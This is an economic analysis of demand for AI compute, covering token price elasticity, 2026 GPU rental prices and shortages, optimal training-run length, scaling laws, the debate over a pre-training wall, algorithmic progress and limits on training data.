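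In the six days after the discount ended, use was 1.38 times as high as during the sale, even though the price had doubled. This is evidence against the possibility that customers had saved up work for a sale they knew would end, since use should then have fallen afterwards. OpenRouter attributed the increase mostly to a few very large customers. About 32 percent of the more than 100,000 customers who had used the two models during the sale kept using them. An elasticity calculated from those six days would have the wrong sign, and the earlier figures may also be unreliable, because a few large customers starting a project can outweigh the effect of price. Alternatively, the sale may have led some companies to try the models and then build them into their products, in which case its full effect would take longer than three weeks to appear.

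Token counts don't directly measure computation, since a customer who switches from a large model to a small one may use more tokens but less computation. OpenAI said it cut list prices because the models had become more efficient to run. If computation per Luna token fell by 80 percent, as its list price did, a 13.8-fold rise in tokens required only about 2.8 times as much computation.

### Short run and long run

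Demirer and colleagues stress that their estimate covers only the short run. A company may take months to decide whether to use a language model, so day-to-day price changes have little effect on that decision, but a steady fall over several years could have a large one. The price of models at GPT-4's level fell about a thousandfold in two years, and token use grew enormously. But we can't calculate a long-run elasticity from this, or from the growth of training runs. The average price per token on OpenRouter stayed roughly constant in 2025 because customers kept moving to better models.

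Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, give one reason the long-run response could be stronger. When tokens are expensive, a developer might have a program ask a model one question and use the answer. When they are cheap, it can be worth building an agent that reasons in many steps, uses other tools and keeps a longer record of its work. In their model, tokens per task rise linearly with the agent's complexity, while each increase in complexity brings less benefit than the last. Developers stop adding complexity when the extra benefit no longer covers the cost of the extra tokens. When the price of tokens falls, they build more complex agents, which use more tokens per task, and they also buy tokens for more tasks.

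When Zhang and Zhang simulated a 50 percent price cut, the agents' depth of reasoning grew by 45 percent, their memory by 38 percent and their use of tools by 25 percent, and the overall elasticity was 1.42. They did not estimate this number from data on real customers. It comes from parameters they chose, such as a tenfold rise in tokens for an advanced agent. They also prove that a price cut raises total spending, provided that developers respond strongly enough by redesigning their agents, but nobody has measured how strongly developers respond. The mechanism is plausible, and day-to-day price data would miss it, because developers don't rebuild their software for a discount that may not last.

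The evidence suggests that the market elasticity of demand for inference is below 1 over days and weeks. It could be well above 1 over years, but no study has established this.

### From inference to training

Labs train models mainly to sell access to them, so customers' demand for tokens affects how much training is worth. The more elastic that demand is, the more revenue a lab can earn from the extra output that a larger run makes possible. In the power-function case of the previous section, if output grows in proportion to training compute, the lab's demand for training compute is as elastic as its customers' demand for tokens.

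The relevant elasticity here is that of demand for an individual lab's products, including demand from customers it wins from rivals, because the lab profits from those customers as much as from any others. An elasticity that is too high for predicting total spending on AI may therefore be about right for predicting what one lab will pay for a larger model. Lisk's estimates of 0.78 and 1.10 are the most relevant, since most of those products belong to companies that train their own models. The estimates fall on either side of 1, and below 1, selling more output lowers a lab's revenue. The lab would then need some other reason to train a larger model, such as being able to charge more for better answers.

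Training differs from inference in other ways that make these estimates a poor guide to training demand. A developer can double the use of a model within seconds, while a lab often reserves its chips a year or more in advance, so the elasticity of training demand is probably close to 0 over a few weeks even if it is high over several years. A customer also pays for each answer, whereas a lab pays for a training run once and spreads the cost over everything it later does with the model. Finally, tokens have millions of possible uses, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. Their decisions depend on funding and on their competitors' plans, and a change of strategy at one company can matter more than a year of falling prices.

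The evidence is therefore compatible with a long-run elasticity for training of 0.5, 1 or 2. An elasticity of exactly 0 over several years fits the evidence less well, because none of these studies, after controlling for quality, found buyers who ignored price. But none of those buyers faced a legal cap or had run out of training data.

Estimating the elasticity for training would require data on what each lab paid per FLOP, how large its runs were and when it decided on their size. It would also require price changes unrelated to the lab's own plans. Google is a possible comparison because it designs its own chips. If Nvidia raised its profit margin, other labs' costs would rise much more than Google's, and researchers could check whether their runs then grew more slowly than Google's. A shortage of memory chips would be a worse test because demand from AI labs helps cause it.

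Even with perfect records, there may be too few frontier runs to estimate the elasticity from price differences between labs. Suppose that prices differ by about 20 percent for reasons unrelated to the labs' demand, while the size of runs varies by a factor of 2 for reasons other than price. Estimating the elasticity to within 0.5 would then take nearly 200 runs. The labs' internal plans could be more informative. Before committing to a large run, a lab presumably compares the costs and expected benefits of several sizes. If it recorded which size it would choose at the current price and at half that price, those two sizes would be enough to calculate its elasticity.

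## Whether cheaper chips reach the training run: shortages, rental prices and reasons to wait

A better chip makes training cheaper only if its price rises by less than its performance. If a new chip does twice as many operations an hour but rents for twice as much, the price per FLOP hasn't changed and the lab has no new reason to train a larger model. Economists use the term *pass-through* for the share of a saving that reaches the buyer.

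Over long periods, buyers of AI chips have received much of the gain from faster chips. Between Nvidia's P100 and H100, speed rose about 100-fold and the price rose sixfold, so about 60 percent of the improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale, went to buyers as extra computation per dollar. The rest went into a higher price, which covers higher production costs as well as Nvidia's profits.

### How shortages hold up the price

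Gains in performance per dollar can take a long time to reach buyers. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the computing capacity sold each quarter was growing about 6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 2.5-fold since. Performance per dollar stayed nearly flat until Blackwell chips spread. No new generation was on sale for most of that time, so the flat trend doesn't prove that Nvidia kept the gains for itself. But cutting the H100's price would have raised performance per dollar even without a new chip, and Nvidia had no need to do that in a shortage.

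The supply of new computation can grow even when factories can't produce more chips. Suppose chip output is fixed but each new chip is twice as fast. The supply of new computation doubles, and if demand hasn't grown, its price has to fall until buyers want all of it. With a market elasticity of 1, the price per FLOP halves and the price of a chip stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, the price per FLOP falls by 29 percent, and the seller can charge 41 percent more for each chip. If demand also doubles, the price per FLOP doesn't fall, and the seller keeps the whole gain by charging twice as much for each chip.

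Component shortages can be worse. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data) and advanced packaging (the manufacturing step that joins the two). Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, has about 2.3 times the H100's peak speed but also more than twice its memory. If memory limits production, factories can make fewer than half as many B200s as H100s, so switching to B200s adds little total computation. Packaging shortages can have the same effect, because larger chips take up more of a packaging line's capacity.

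Memory also makes up 30 to 40 percent of the cost of building an AI chip, according to IntuitionLabs, up from under 20 percent two generations earlier. At 35 percent, doubling memory prices would raise the cost of building the chip by 35 percent, cancelling most of a year's normal gain in performance per dollar.

### Rental prices in 2026

Because a chip such as the H100 doesn't change, changes in its rent show how much renters benefit from progress in newer chips. If newer chips offer 49 percent more computation per dollar each year and renters get the full benefit, the H100's rent has to fall by about a third a year to stay competitive. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis publishes a price history with its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The table shows the middle half of the prices it found for one-year contracts.

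| Period | H100 rent per hour, one-year contract |
|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 |

From late 2023 to October 2025, the midpoint rental price fell by about 24 percent a year, so renters received a good part of the gain. By April 2026, it had risen enough to reverse more than half of that fall. From February 2026, chips for rent on demand, without a long contract, were sold out. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise partly to newly funded AI companies, and reports that customers who had on-demand chips refused to give them up even at higher prices. When chips are sold out, the listed price understates the shortage, because a lab that needs more chips can't get them at that price.

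According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the hourly price of renting a GPU, the type of chip that Nvidia makes, had risen about 30 percent by May. If a lab had to pay 30 percent more per FLOP, its training run would shrink by 12 percent with a price elasticity of 0.5, 23 percent with an elasticity of 1 and 41 percent with an elasticity of 2. A lab with an older contract still pays the old price, but when it trains on those chips it gives up the income it could earn by renting them out. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, agreed to rent a whole data centre and part of another to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year.

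Renting newer chips briefly made computation almost no cheaper. When the H100 rented for $2.82 an hour on SemiAnalysis' composite index, the B200 rented for $3.68. Because the B200 is faster, a FLOP was about 43 percent cheaper on it. But on 30 May the B200 reached $6.11 on the price platform Ornn, according to TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026). At that rent, a FLOP on a B200 costs as much as one on an H100 at $2.70, which is close to what H100s rented for. Ornn and SemiAnalysis collect prices differently, so part of the jump may come from the method.

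The B200's rent fell back in June, and traders on the prediction market Kalshi doubted that it would pass its peak again. But in November, B200s for immediate use still cost 28 percent more than in May, according to Silicon Data figures in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Rents for the H100 and older chips rose much less. Prices rose by 22 percent for 12-month contracts and 14 percent for 24-month contracts. The smaller rise for longer contracts suggests that buyers and sellers expected the shortage to ease. Frontier labs tend to reserve chips for years, so they faced a smaller increase than spot renters did.

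EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October customers of neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, paid $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the median advertised price was $3.53. SemiAnalysis' composite index stood at $2.84 a year earlier. The indexes aren't strictly comparable, but they show no sign of the one-third fall that full pass-through would have brought.

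The price of using AI, measured per token, fell sharply in 2026 while GPU rents rose, according to Phillips (2026) in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*. Phillips attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Cheaper tokens are therefore poor evidence that training has become cheaper.

The chip shortage began to ease in late November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply, and a second article, *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, suggested that some developers had reserved too much. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, cut its rents for Blackwell chips by nearly 30 percent, and Anthropic handed back chips, according to Parekh. He adds that US curbs on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips may free up more chips for US labs.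 If the excess lasts, labs could see in 2027 the gains from cheaper chips that they missed in 2026 because of the shortage.

A shortage therefore stops cheaper chips from leading to larger training runs even if labs' demand is elastic, because labs don't get the lower price until supply catches up.

Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause of the tight supply in early 2026, though it estimates that the five labs with the most computation together used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. While their share is that small, labs can grow faster than chip production by outbidding other buyers. In Epoch AI's illustration, two labs together start with 20 percent of the world's AI computation and quadruple what they have every year, while the world's total triples. They would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent within five. After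 that, their growth would depend on how fast the industry could make chips, and their orders would largely determine the price.

### Why a lab might start later

Even when improvements reach a lab, they give it a reason to delay training. A run that starts later can use better chips and methods, but has less time before the model is due.

Suppose that a lab has to finish a model on a fixed date and can afford a cluster of chips worth a fixed number of dollars. It chooses its chips and methods at the start and keeps them throughout. If the run lasts L years, they are L years old when it ends. Let g be the combined yearly rate at which chips and methods improve, with continuous compounding, so that an improvement of 1.49 times a year corresponds to g = ln 1.49, or 0.40. The useful computation in the run is proportional to

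L × exp(−gL)

The first factor is the length of the run, and the second is the disadvantage of starting with older technology. The derivative with respect to L is (1 − gL) × exp(−gL). It is positive for short runs and negative for long ones, so the best length is where it equals 0:

L = 1/g

If only chips improve, by a factor of 1.49 a year, g is ln 1.49, or 0.40, and the best length is 1/0.40, or about 2.5 years. If algorithmic progress also makes each FLOP three times as useful every year, g is ln 1.49 + ln 3, or 1.50, and the best length falls to 8 months. The table shows how much useful computation the same money buys at other lengths, as a percentage of the maximum.

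| Length of the run | Only chips improve | Chips and algorithms improve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 32% | 82% |
| 8 months | 55% | 100% |
| 12 months | 73% | 91% |
| 24 months | 98% | 41% |

A lab that misses the best run length by a few months loses little, but with a two-year run it would lose more than half of what it could have had. Better algorithms don't add FLOP, so the first column also shows the effect on the number of FLOP. A lab that chooses 8 months over two and a half years gets a better model but uses 45 percent fewer FLOP.

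Epoch AI reached a similar limit of 8.6 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. It assumed the same algorithmic progress but slower progress in chips, a factor of 1.35 a year, and the formula above reproduces its result. The uncertainty comes mainly from the rate of algorithmic progress. If chips improve by a factor of 1.49 a year, the best run would last 11 months with algorithmic progress of a factor of 2 a year, and 5.5 months with a factor of 6.

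### Faster progress and shorter runs

Faster chip progress shortens the best length for a training run, which partly offsets the rebound. If chips improve by a factor of 1.49 a year instead of 1.35, the best length falls from 8.6 to 8.0 months, and the same cluster does about 7 percent fewer FLOP. But this loss happens once, while the faster progress adds about 10 percent more computation per dollar every year, so within about 15 months the largest run would be bigger than with slower progress. Faster algorithmic progress also shortens the run, but it adds no FLOP to compensate.

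A lab has a reason to wait only if it expects computation to keep getting cheaper. A past price cut that nobody expects to continue just gives it more computation. If a shortage keeps rents rising, waiting becomes less attractive, so runs become more expensive and slightly longer. For example, if the rent of every chip rose by 30 percent a year, computation per dollar would improve by only 15 percent a year, and the best run would last 9.7 months.

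The formula assumes smooth progress, but chips improve in jumps when a new generation comes out. Suppose a model is due in 12 months and the next generation will double performance per dollar. If the new chips arrive in 4 months, waiting for them leaves 8 months at double speed, equivalent to 16 months on the old chips. If they arrive in 7 months, waiting gives the equivalent of only 10 months, so the lab would do better to start at once and use all 12. Epoch AI doesn't expect such jumps to change its conclusion substantially.

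### What happens when runs stop getting longer

Using data on 38 large language models released after 2020, Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute. On that trend, runs will reach the limit of eight or nine months around May 2027, with a confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold. Cheaper chips would still make runs larger, because a cluster costing the same would do more computation in the same time.

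Labs could also make up for the lost growth by using more chips at once. If a lab had a fixed total budget and could rent as many chips as it wanted, it would do best to wait and train on a huge number of the newest chips just before the deadline. In practice, the number of chips it can get and the difficulty of making them work together limit how short a run can be.

An earlier version of Epoch AI's analysis counted growing budgets as another reason to wait, because a lab that starts later can afford a larger cluster. If spending per run grows 3.5-fold a year, including that growth in g cuts the best run length to 4.4 months. Epoch AI now gives this less weight, because a lab can, with some engineering effort, add newly bought chips during a run. A lab can also add some better methods, such as improved data, to a run already under way, though a new network design usually means starting again.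 The more a lab can upgrade during a run, the less it gains by waiting to start and the longer its best run becomes.

Using more chips at once requires either a larger data centre or several that train the same model and exchange updates over long-distance links. The largest data centres take about two years to build, so a lab that wants a bigger cluster when the limit arrives in 2027 should already have ordered it.

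Training runs can still grow on existing sites. The largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. A run that used all of it for eight months at 30 percent utilisation would total about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly nine times the reported size of GPT-6 Astra's training run. At October's rental price of $2.74 an hour per H100, it would cost $24 billion, about half of what OpenAI has committed to spend on all its computation in 2026.

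## Diminishing returns to larger runs

Whether a lab would want to pay for a run that filled Colossus 2 depends on how much better the model would be. Each extra FLOP improves a model less than the one before it, but the diminishing returns that researchers have measured are gradual. If the price of computation fell, they would lead a lab to spend slightly less on a run, but the run would still be larger than before.

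### Scaling laws

Pre-training reduces a model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text. To calculate it, researchers look at the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14 percent. A scaling law relates loss to the size of the run, C:

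loss = floor + a × C^(−α)

Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can get its loss below a certain floor. The loss above that floor is the reducible loss, and the exponent α determines how fast it shrinks. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that a power law of this kind is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put α at about 0.05. Their formula has no floor, so it treats the whole loss as reducible. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and arrived at what people now call the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model they built to test it:

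loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, training compute, C, is about 6ND floating-point operations. As C grows, a lab gets the lowest loss by increasing N and D together, with N growing as C^0.45 and D as C^0.55. The two terms of the loss that depend on N and D then each shrink as C^(−0.15).

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart in the Chinchilla paper and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected fit has a floor of 1.82 and implies an α of about 0.18.

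| | Kaplan and colleagues | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Fall in reducible loss from 10 times the compute | 11% | 29% | 34% |
| Compute needed to halve reducible loss | × 1,000,000 | × 100 | × 50 |
| Price elasticity, 1/(1+α) | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The floor explains much of the gap between the first column and the others. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, total loss falls with an exponent of about 0.07 for runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP and 0.04 for runs of 10²¹ FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues measured a similar exponent on models of roughly that size.

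All these experiments were tiny by today's standards; GPT-6 Astra's reported training compute is over a thousand times Chinchilla's. Even so, Hoffmann and colleagues saw their curve bend slightly for larger models. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula fits the original data well but predicts larger runs less accurately the further it extrapolates.

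### Why the elasticity stays close to 1

The last row of the table comes from the ceiling case of the lab's decision, in which a run is worth Vmax − K·C^(−a) and the elasticity is 1/(1+a). If value rises in proportion to the fall in loss, a equals α. With an α of 0.15, halving the price of computation makes the run 83 percent larger and reduces spending on it by 9 percent, which barely qualifies as a weak break.

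The smallest exponent gives the highest elasticity because loss then falls most slowly. A larger run leaves almost as much to gain as before, so the lab has nearly as much reason to enlarge the run again. The elasticity would drop to 0.5 only if ten times the computation removed 90 percent of the reducible loss.

Poor returns make the best run smaller. In the formula for the best size, C = (aK/p)^(1/(1+a)), halving K has the same effect as doubling the price. If a lab with a = 0.15 discovered that larger models were worth half as much as it had thought, it would cut its next run by 45 percent. After that cut, a given fall in the price of computation would still increase the size of its runs by the same percentage as before. Diminishing returns would stop cheaper computation from producing larger runs only if loss stopped falling altogether or further reductions in loss were worth nothing.

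### Loss, capability and revenue

Nobody has shown that a model's value rises in proportion to the fall in its loss. Customers pay for what a model can do, so at least three relationships matter: how loss depends on computation, how capability depends on loss, and how revenue depends on capability. Scaling laws describe only the first. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP lowers total loss from about 1.88 to 1.86, or 1 percent, but a lab can infer very little from that about what the larger model would earn.

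Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the training computation of 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. After controlling for developer and release period, they found that ten times the computation raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. That increase takes a model from 50 to 69 percent, or from 90 to just over 95 percent. Progress therefore looks slower near the top of the scale, even though the larger model there makes fewer than half as many mistakes.

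Some benchmarks also have ceilings below 100 percent. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses thousands of models with openly available parameters to estimate the best score developers can reach with a given amount of pre-training. As pre-training compute increases, this score follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. On four of six benchmarks, the curve barely moved from one generation of models to the next. On hard mathematics problems it kept shifting upward, so developers could reach higher scores with the same amount of pre-training.

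Near the top of an S-curve like this, the gap to the ceiling shrinks as a power of compute, so a lab paid in proportion to its benchmark score would again be in the ceiling case. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues found, the exponent would be about 0.34 and the elasticity 0.74.

Long tasks can have the opposite effect. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a model that completes each step of a task correctly with probability p. If steps are independent and one mistake ruins the task, the longest task that the model completes half the time has

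H = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

steps. At 99 percent accuracy per step, H is 69. Suppose that mistakes become rarer in proportion to reducible loss. With an α of 0.15, ten times the computation then raises accuracy only to 99.3 percent, but H rises to 98. If customers pay in proportion to the length of the tasks a model can do, value grows roughly as C^0.15. This is a power function, and the elasticity is 1/(1 − 0.15), or 1.18. The same improvement in loss therefore gives an elasticity of 0.87 or 1.18, depending on what customers pay for.

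The gain is much less useful to customers with short tasks, since someone who asks a chatbot single questions will hardly notice the difference between 99 and 99.3 percent. A larger run can also fall far short of the reliability a customer needs. To succeed at 90 percent of 100-step tasks, a model can make only about one mistake per thousand steps. Under the same assumptions, a lab whose model makes one mistake per hundred steps would need a run about three million times larger to reach that level, so it would do better to have the model check its work.

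Sinha and colleagues also tested whether larger models can carry out longer tasks. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but larger ones kept the total correct for many more turns, with no sign of diminishing returns across the three or four sizes available in each family. The models became less accurate as they went on, partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes made them more likely to make new ones. Larger models had this problem too, but models that reasoned before answering did not. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage even four steps in one turn, while its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100. Even if reliability on long tasks is very valuable, a lab may have little reason to buy more pre-training if it can get the same reliability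 more cheaply in other ways.

### The pre-training wall

In late 2024, news reports said that larger pre-training runs no longer improved models enough to justify their cost, and people began to say that scaling had hit a wall. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) reviews the debate. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, seemed to confirm the reports. Josh You of Epoch AI thought that OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-5 then used less pre-training than GPT-4.5, and Grok 4, despite its size, wasn't clearly better than smaller rivals.

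These are weak grounds for concluding that scale had stopped working. Mertens and colleagues found that among models that the same company released in the same period, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency get about 41 times as much out of their computation as those at the 10th. A well-made model can therefore easily beat one with ten times its computation. GPT-4.5 also had the best MMLU-Pro score of any model in the last part of their data. Its lower coding score shows that OpenAI could have spent its money better, but it is weak evidence against scaling laws, which compare models that differ only in size.

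OpenAI also had practical reasons not to train a much larger model in 2025. Josh You estimated that the company had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of the year and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for months. OpenAI also needed its GPUs to serve customers and run experiments. Reasoning training offered similar gains for a fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that pre-training was only "waiting for reasoning to catch up".

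If pre-training had hit a wall, runs would have stayed small even after labs got more chips. On McGrew's explanation, pre-training only gave smaller gains than reasoning for the same compute for a while, so labs would return to larger runs once they had more chips and had used up the easy gains from reasoning. You's forecast was that no pre-training run would reach 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. GPT-6 Astra nearly reached that size in 2026, though its reported total may include a good deal of RL.

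Anthropic's Claude Mythos models may be another case. Anthropic hasn't published their size, but outsiders have guessed that pre-training took around 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is what 200,000 H100s would perform in three months at 40 percent utilisation, using 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's peak speed. The guess is based on how many chips Anthropic probably had, so it is much weaker evidence than the labs' own measurements of loss.

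### Loss curves from the labs

Labs rarely publish their models' losses, but OpenAI did in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that loss is the best guide to progress in AI, and gives the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on code kept out of their training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further large changes in what models can do between 0.70 and 0.68. Loss therefore fell by about 0.15 between GPT-4 and a model that does new mathematics, though RL and longer reasoning also contributed to the gain in ability.

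Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as evidence that pretraining has not plateaued, and loss has clearly not reached its floor. But the data don't show how much of the improvement came from larger runs. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Steady growth in computation can't explain this acceleration. If α is 0.15 and runs grow 5-fold every year, each year's fall in loss should be about a fifth smaller than the last.

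Part of the explanation may be that OpenAI's released models grew little between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the slow period partly reflects how loss changes without much more scale. Better methods probably account for much of the rest. Because the test consists of OpenAI's own code, training on more or better code might also lower loss on the test faster than on other text.

Anthropic responded in December with its own curve, which shows that its models' loss has also kept falling. The curve appears in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), by Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026) adds that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data. Kaplan considers loss a good predictor of how strong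 a model will be after pre-training, but it doesn't measure what the model then learns through RL.

RL also makes it hard to infer the returns to pre-training from broader measures of capability. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of capabilities. The best models have gained 14 points a year on it since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. The faster growth shows that capabilities aren't stagnating, but reasoning training and longer answers could have caused all of the speedup.

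The 6 points are more informative. Training compute grew exponentially while the index for these models rose in a straight line, which suggests that each doubling of compute adds about the same number of points. If value rose in proportion to the index, this would be the logarithmic case, with an elasticity of 1. But better algorithms also contributed to the 6 points, and customers may not pay in proportion to the index, because its scale is a statistical convention.

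Experiments on small models test more directly whether RL makes larger pre-trained models unnecessary. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a single scaling law to pre-training and RL. As the total computation budget grows, the best model size rises from 50 million to 680 million parameters. The best share for RL rises from about 20 to 28 percent, so pre-training still receives most of the larger budget. Frontier models are thousands of times larger, and the best split for them could be quite different. In the broadest assessment of frontier models, the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) attribute a growing part of recent gains to techniques applied after pre-training but find that more computation for pre-training still improves capabilities.

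The evidence therefore fits McGrew's explanation better than the claim that larger runs had stopped improving models. Labs spent a smaller share of their budgets on pre-training because other ways of improving models were cheaper, but larger runs still made models better.

### Whether better algorithms can replace scale

Even if larger runs still help, a lab may not need them if better methods bring the same improvement. Anthropic, for example, has stayed at the frontier even though most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used at most about a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's reported computation. Its strongest models may have used more.

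AI systems now do part of the research that leads to such methods. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could come as soon as 2027. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks more efficient use of computation is a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

With the Chinchilla elasticity of 0.87, a method that makes every FLOP three times as useful at any scale shrinks the best run by 13 percent. Cheaper chips work in the other direction and, at 49 percent more computation per dollar each year, enlarge the run by 41 percent. The two effects cancel out when algorithmic progress per year equals

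1.49^(1/α)

With an α of 0.15, that is a factor of about 14 a year, and with 0.18 it is about 9. The current estimate is about 3. AI would therefore have to speed up algorithmic research a great deal before better methods shrank the largest runs, even if value depended only on loss. If value instead grew with task length, with an elasticity of 1.18, each threefold gain would enlarge the run by 21 percent.

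Many methods also work better at larger scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed modern improvements from small models one at a time, they could explain less than a factor of 10. Much more came from the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, the type used in today's language models. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They extrapolated that this switch and the Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and data account for 88 percent of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

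Methods whose advantage grows with the size of the run give a lab a reason to train larger models. Suppose such a method makes computation three times as useful at the lab's current scale. In the ceiling case with an α of 0.15, the best run gets larger if the advantage would reach about 4.5-fold at ten times that scale. If the advantage grows more slowly, the lab saves some of the computation.

Mertens and colleagues found a different pattern in finished models. They attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to computation, and found that better methods mainly improved small models. Among major developers, the computation needed to reach a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold in about two years. The two studies are compatible, because Gundlach and colleagues measured pre-training loss across changes of architecture, whereas the small models that Mertens and colleagues studied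 may also have scored well because of fine-tuning and the use of larger models in their training. But Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025, when reasoning models were new, and count only pre-training compute, so the frontier may depend less on scale now.

Neither study covers methods that AI systems have invented. The largest runs will gain little from these methods if they mostly save computation on small models, but could become worth much more than they are today if the methods resemble the switch to transformers.

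## Limits on training data

The scaling laws in the previous section assume that a lab with more computation also has more text to train on. A lab with enough money can order more chips, but most training text comes from what people have already written, and that supply grows slowly. If labs ran out of useful text, they might have no reason to train larger models, even if computation were very cheap.

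### How much text a run needs

Training compute is C = 6ND, and by the usual Chinchilla rule of thumb, a lab gets the lowest loss for its computation with about 20 tokens (D) per parameter (N). Setting N = D/20 gives

D = √(20C/6)

The tokens needed therefore grow with the square root of computation, so a run 100 times as large needs ten times as much text.

| Size of the run | Training tokens | Parameters |
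|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 41 trillion | 2 trillion |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (about GPT-6 Astra's reported size) | 58 trillion | 2.9 trillion |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 183 trillion | 9.1 trillion |
| 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 300 trillion | 15 trillion |

For comparison, Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 15.6 trillion tokens.

Paying people to write more would do little to relieve a shortage of training data. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) calculates that ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That is roughly 90 trillion tokens, enough for a training run only about twice the size of GPT-6 Astra's.

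### How much text there is

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Google's index contains about 250 billion web pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At 4 bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. Their central estimate, which allows for the uncertainty in each factor, is 510 trillion (95 percent interval: 130 to 2,100 trillion). They judge that only 10 to 40 percent of web text is good enough for training, which leaves roughly 100 trillion tokens. Training on the same text several times could be as useful as training once on three to five times as much text.

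Epoch AI estimates the "effective stock" of training text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. This figure already includes the benefit of repetition, though people often read it as the amount of distinct text. To get that much from the public web, a lab would have to train on about 100 trillion distinct tokens at least three times.

The compute used in a training run grows with the square of the data, so the tenfold uncertainty about the stock of data becomes a hundredfold uncertainty about the largest run it can supply, from 3 × 10²⁷ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If runs kept growing 5-fold a year from 10²⁷ FLOP, they would reach the lower figure in about eight months and the upper one in three and a half years. Villalobos and colleagues expected labs to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

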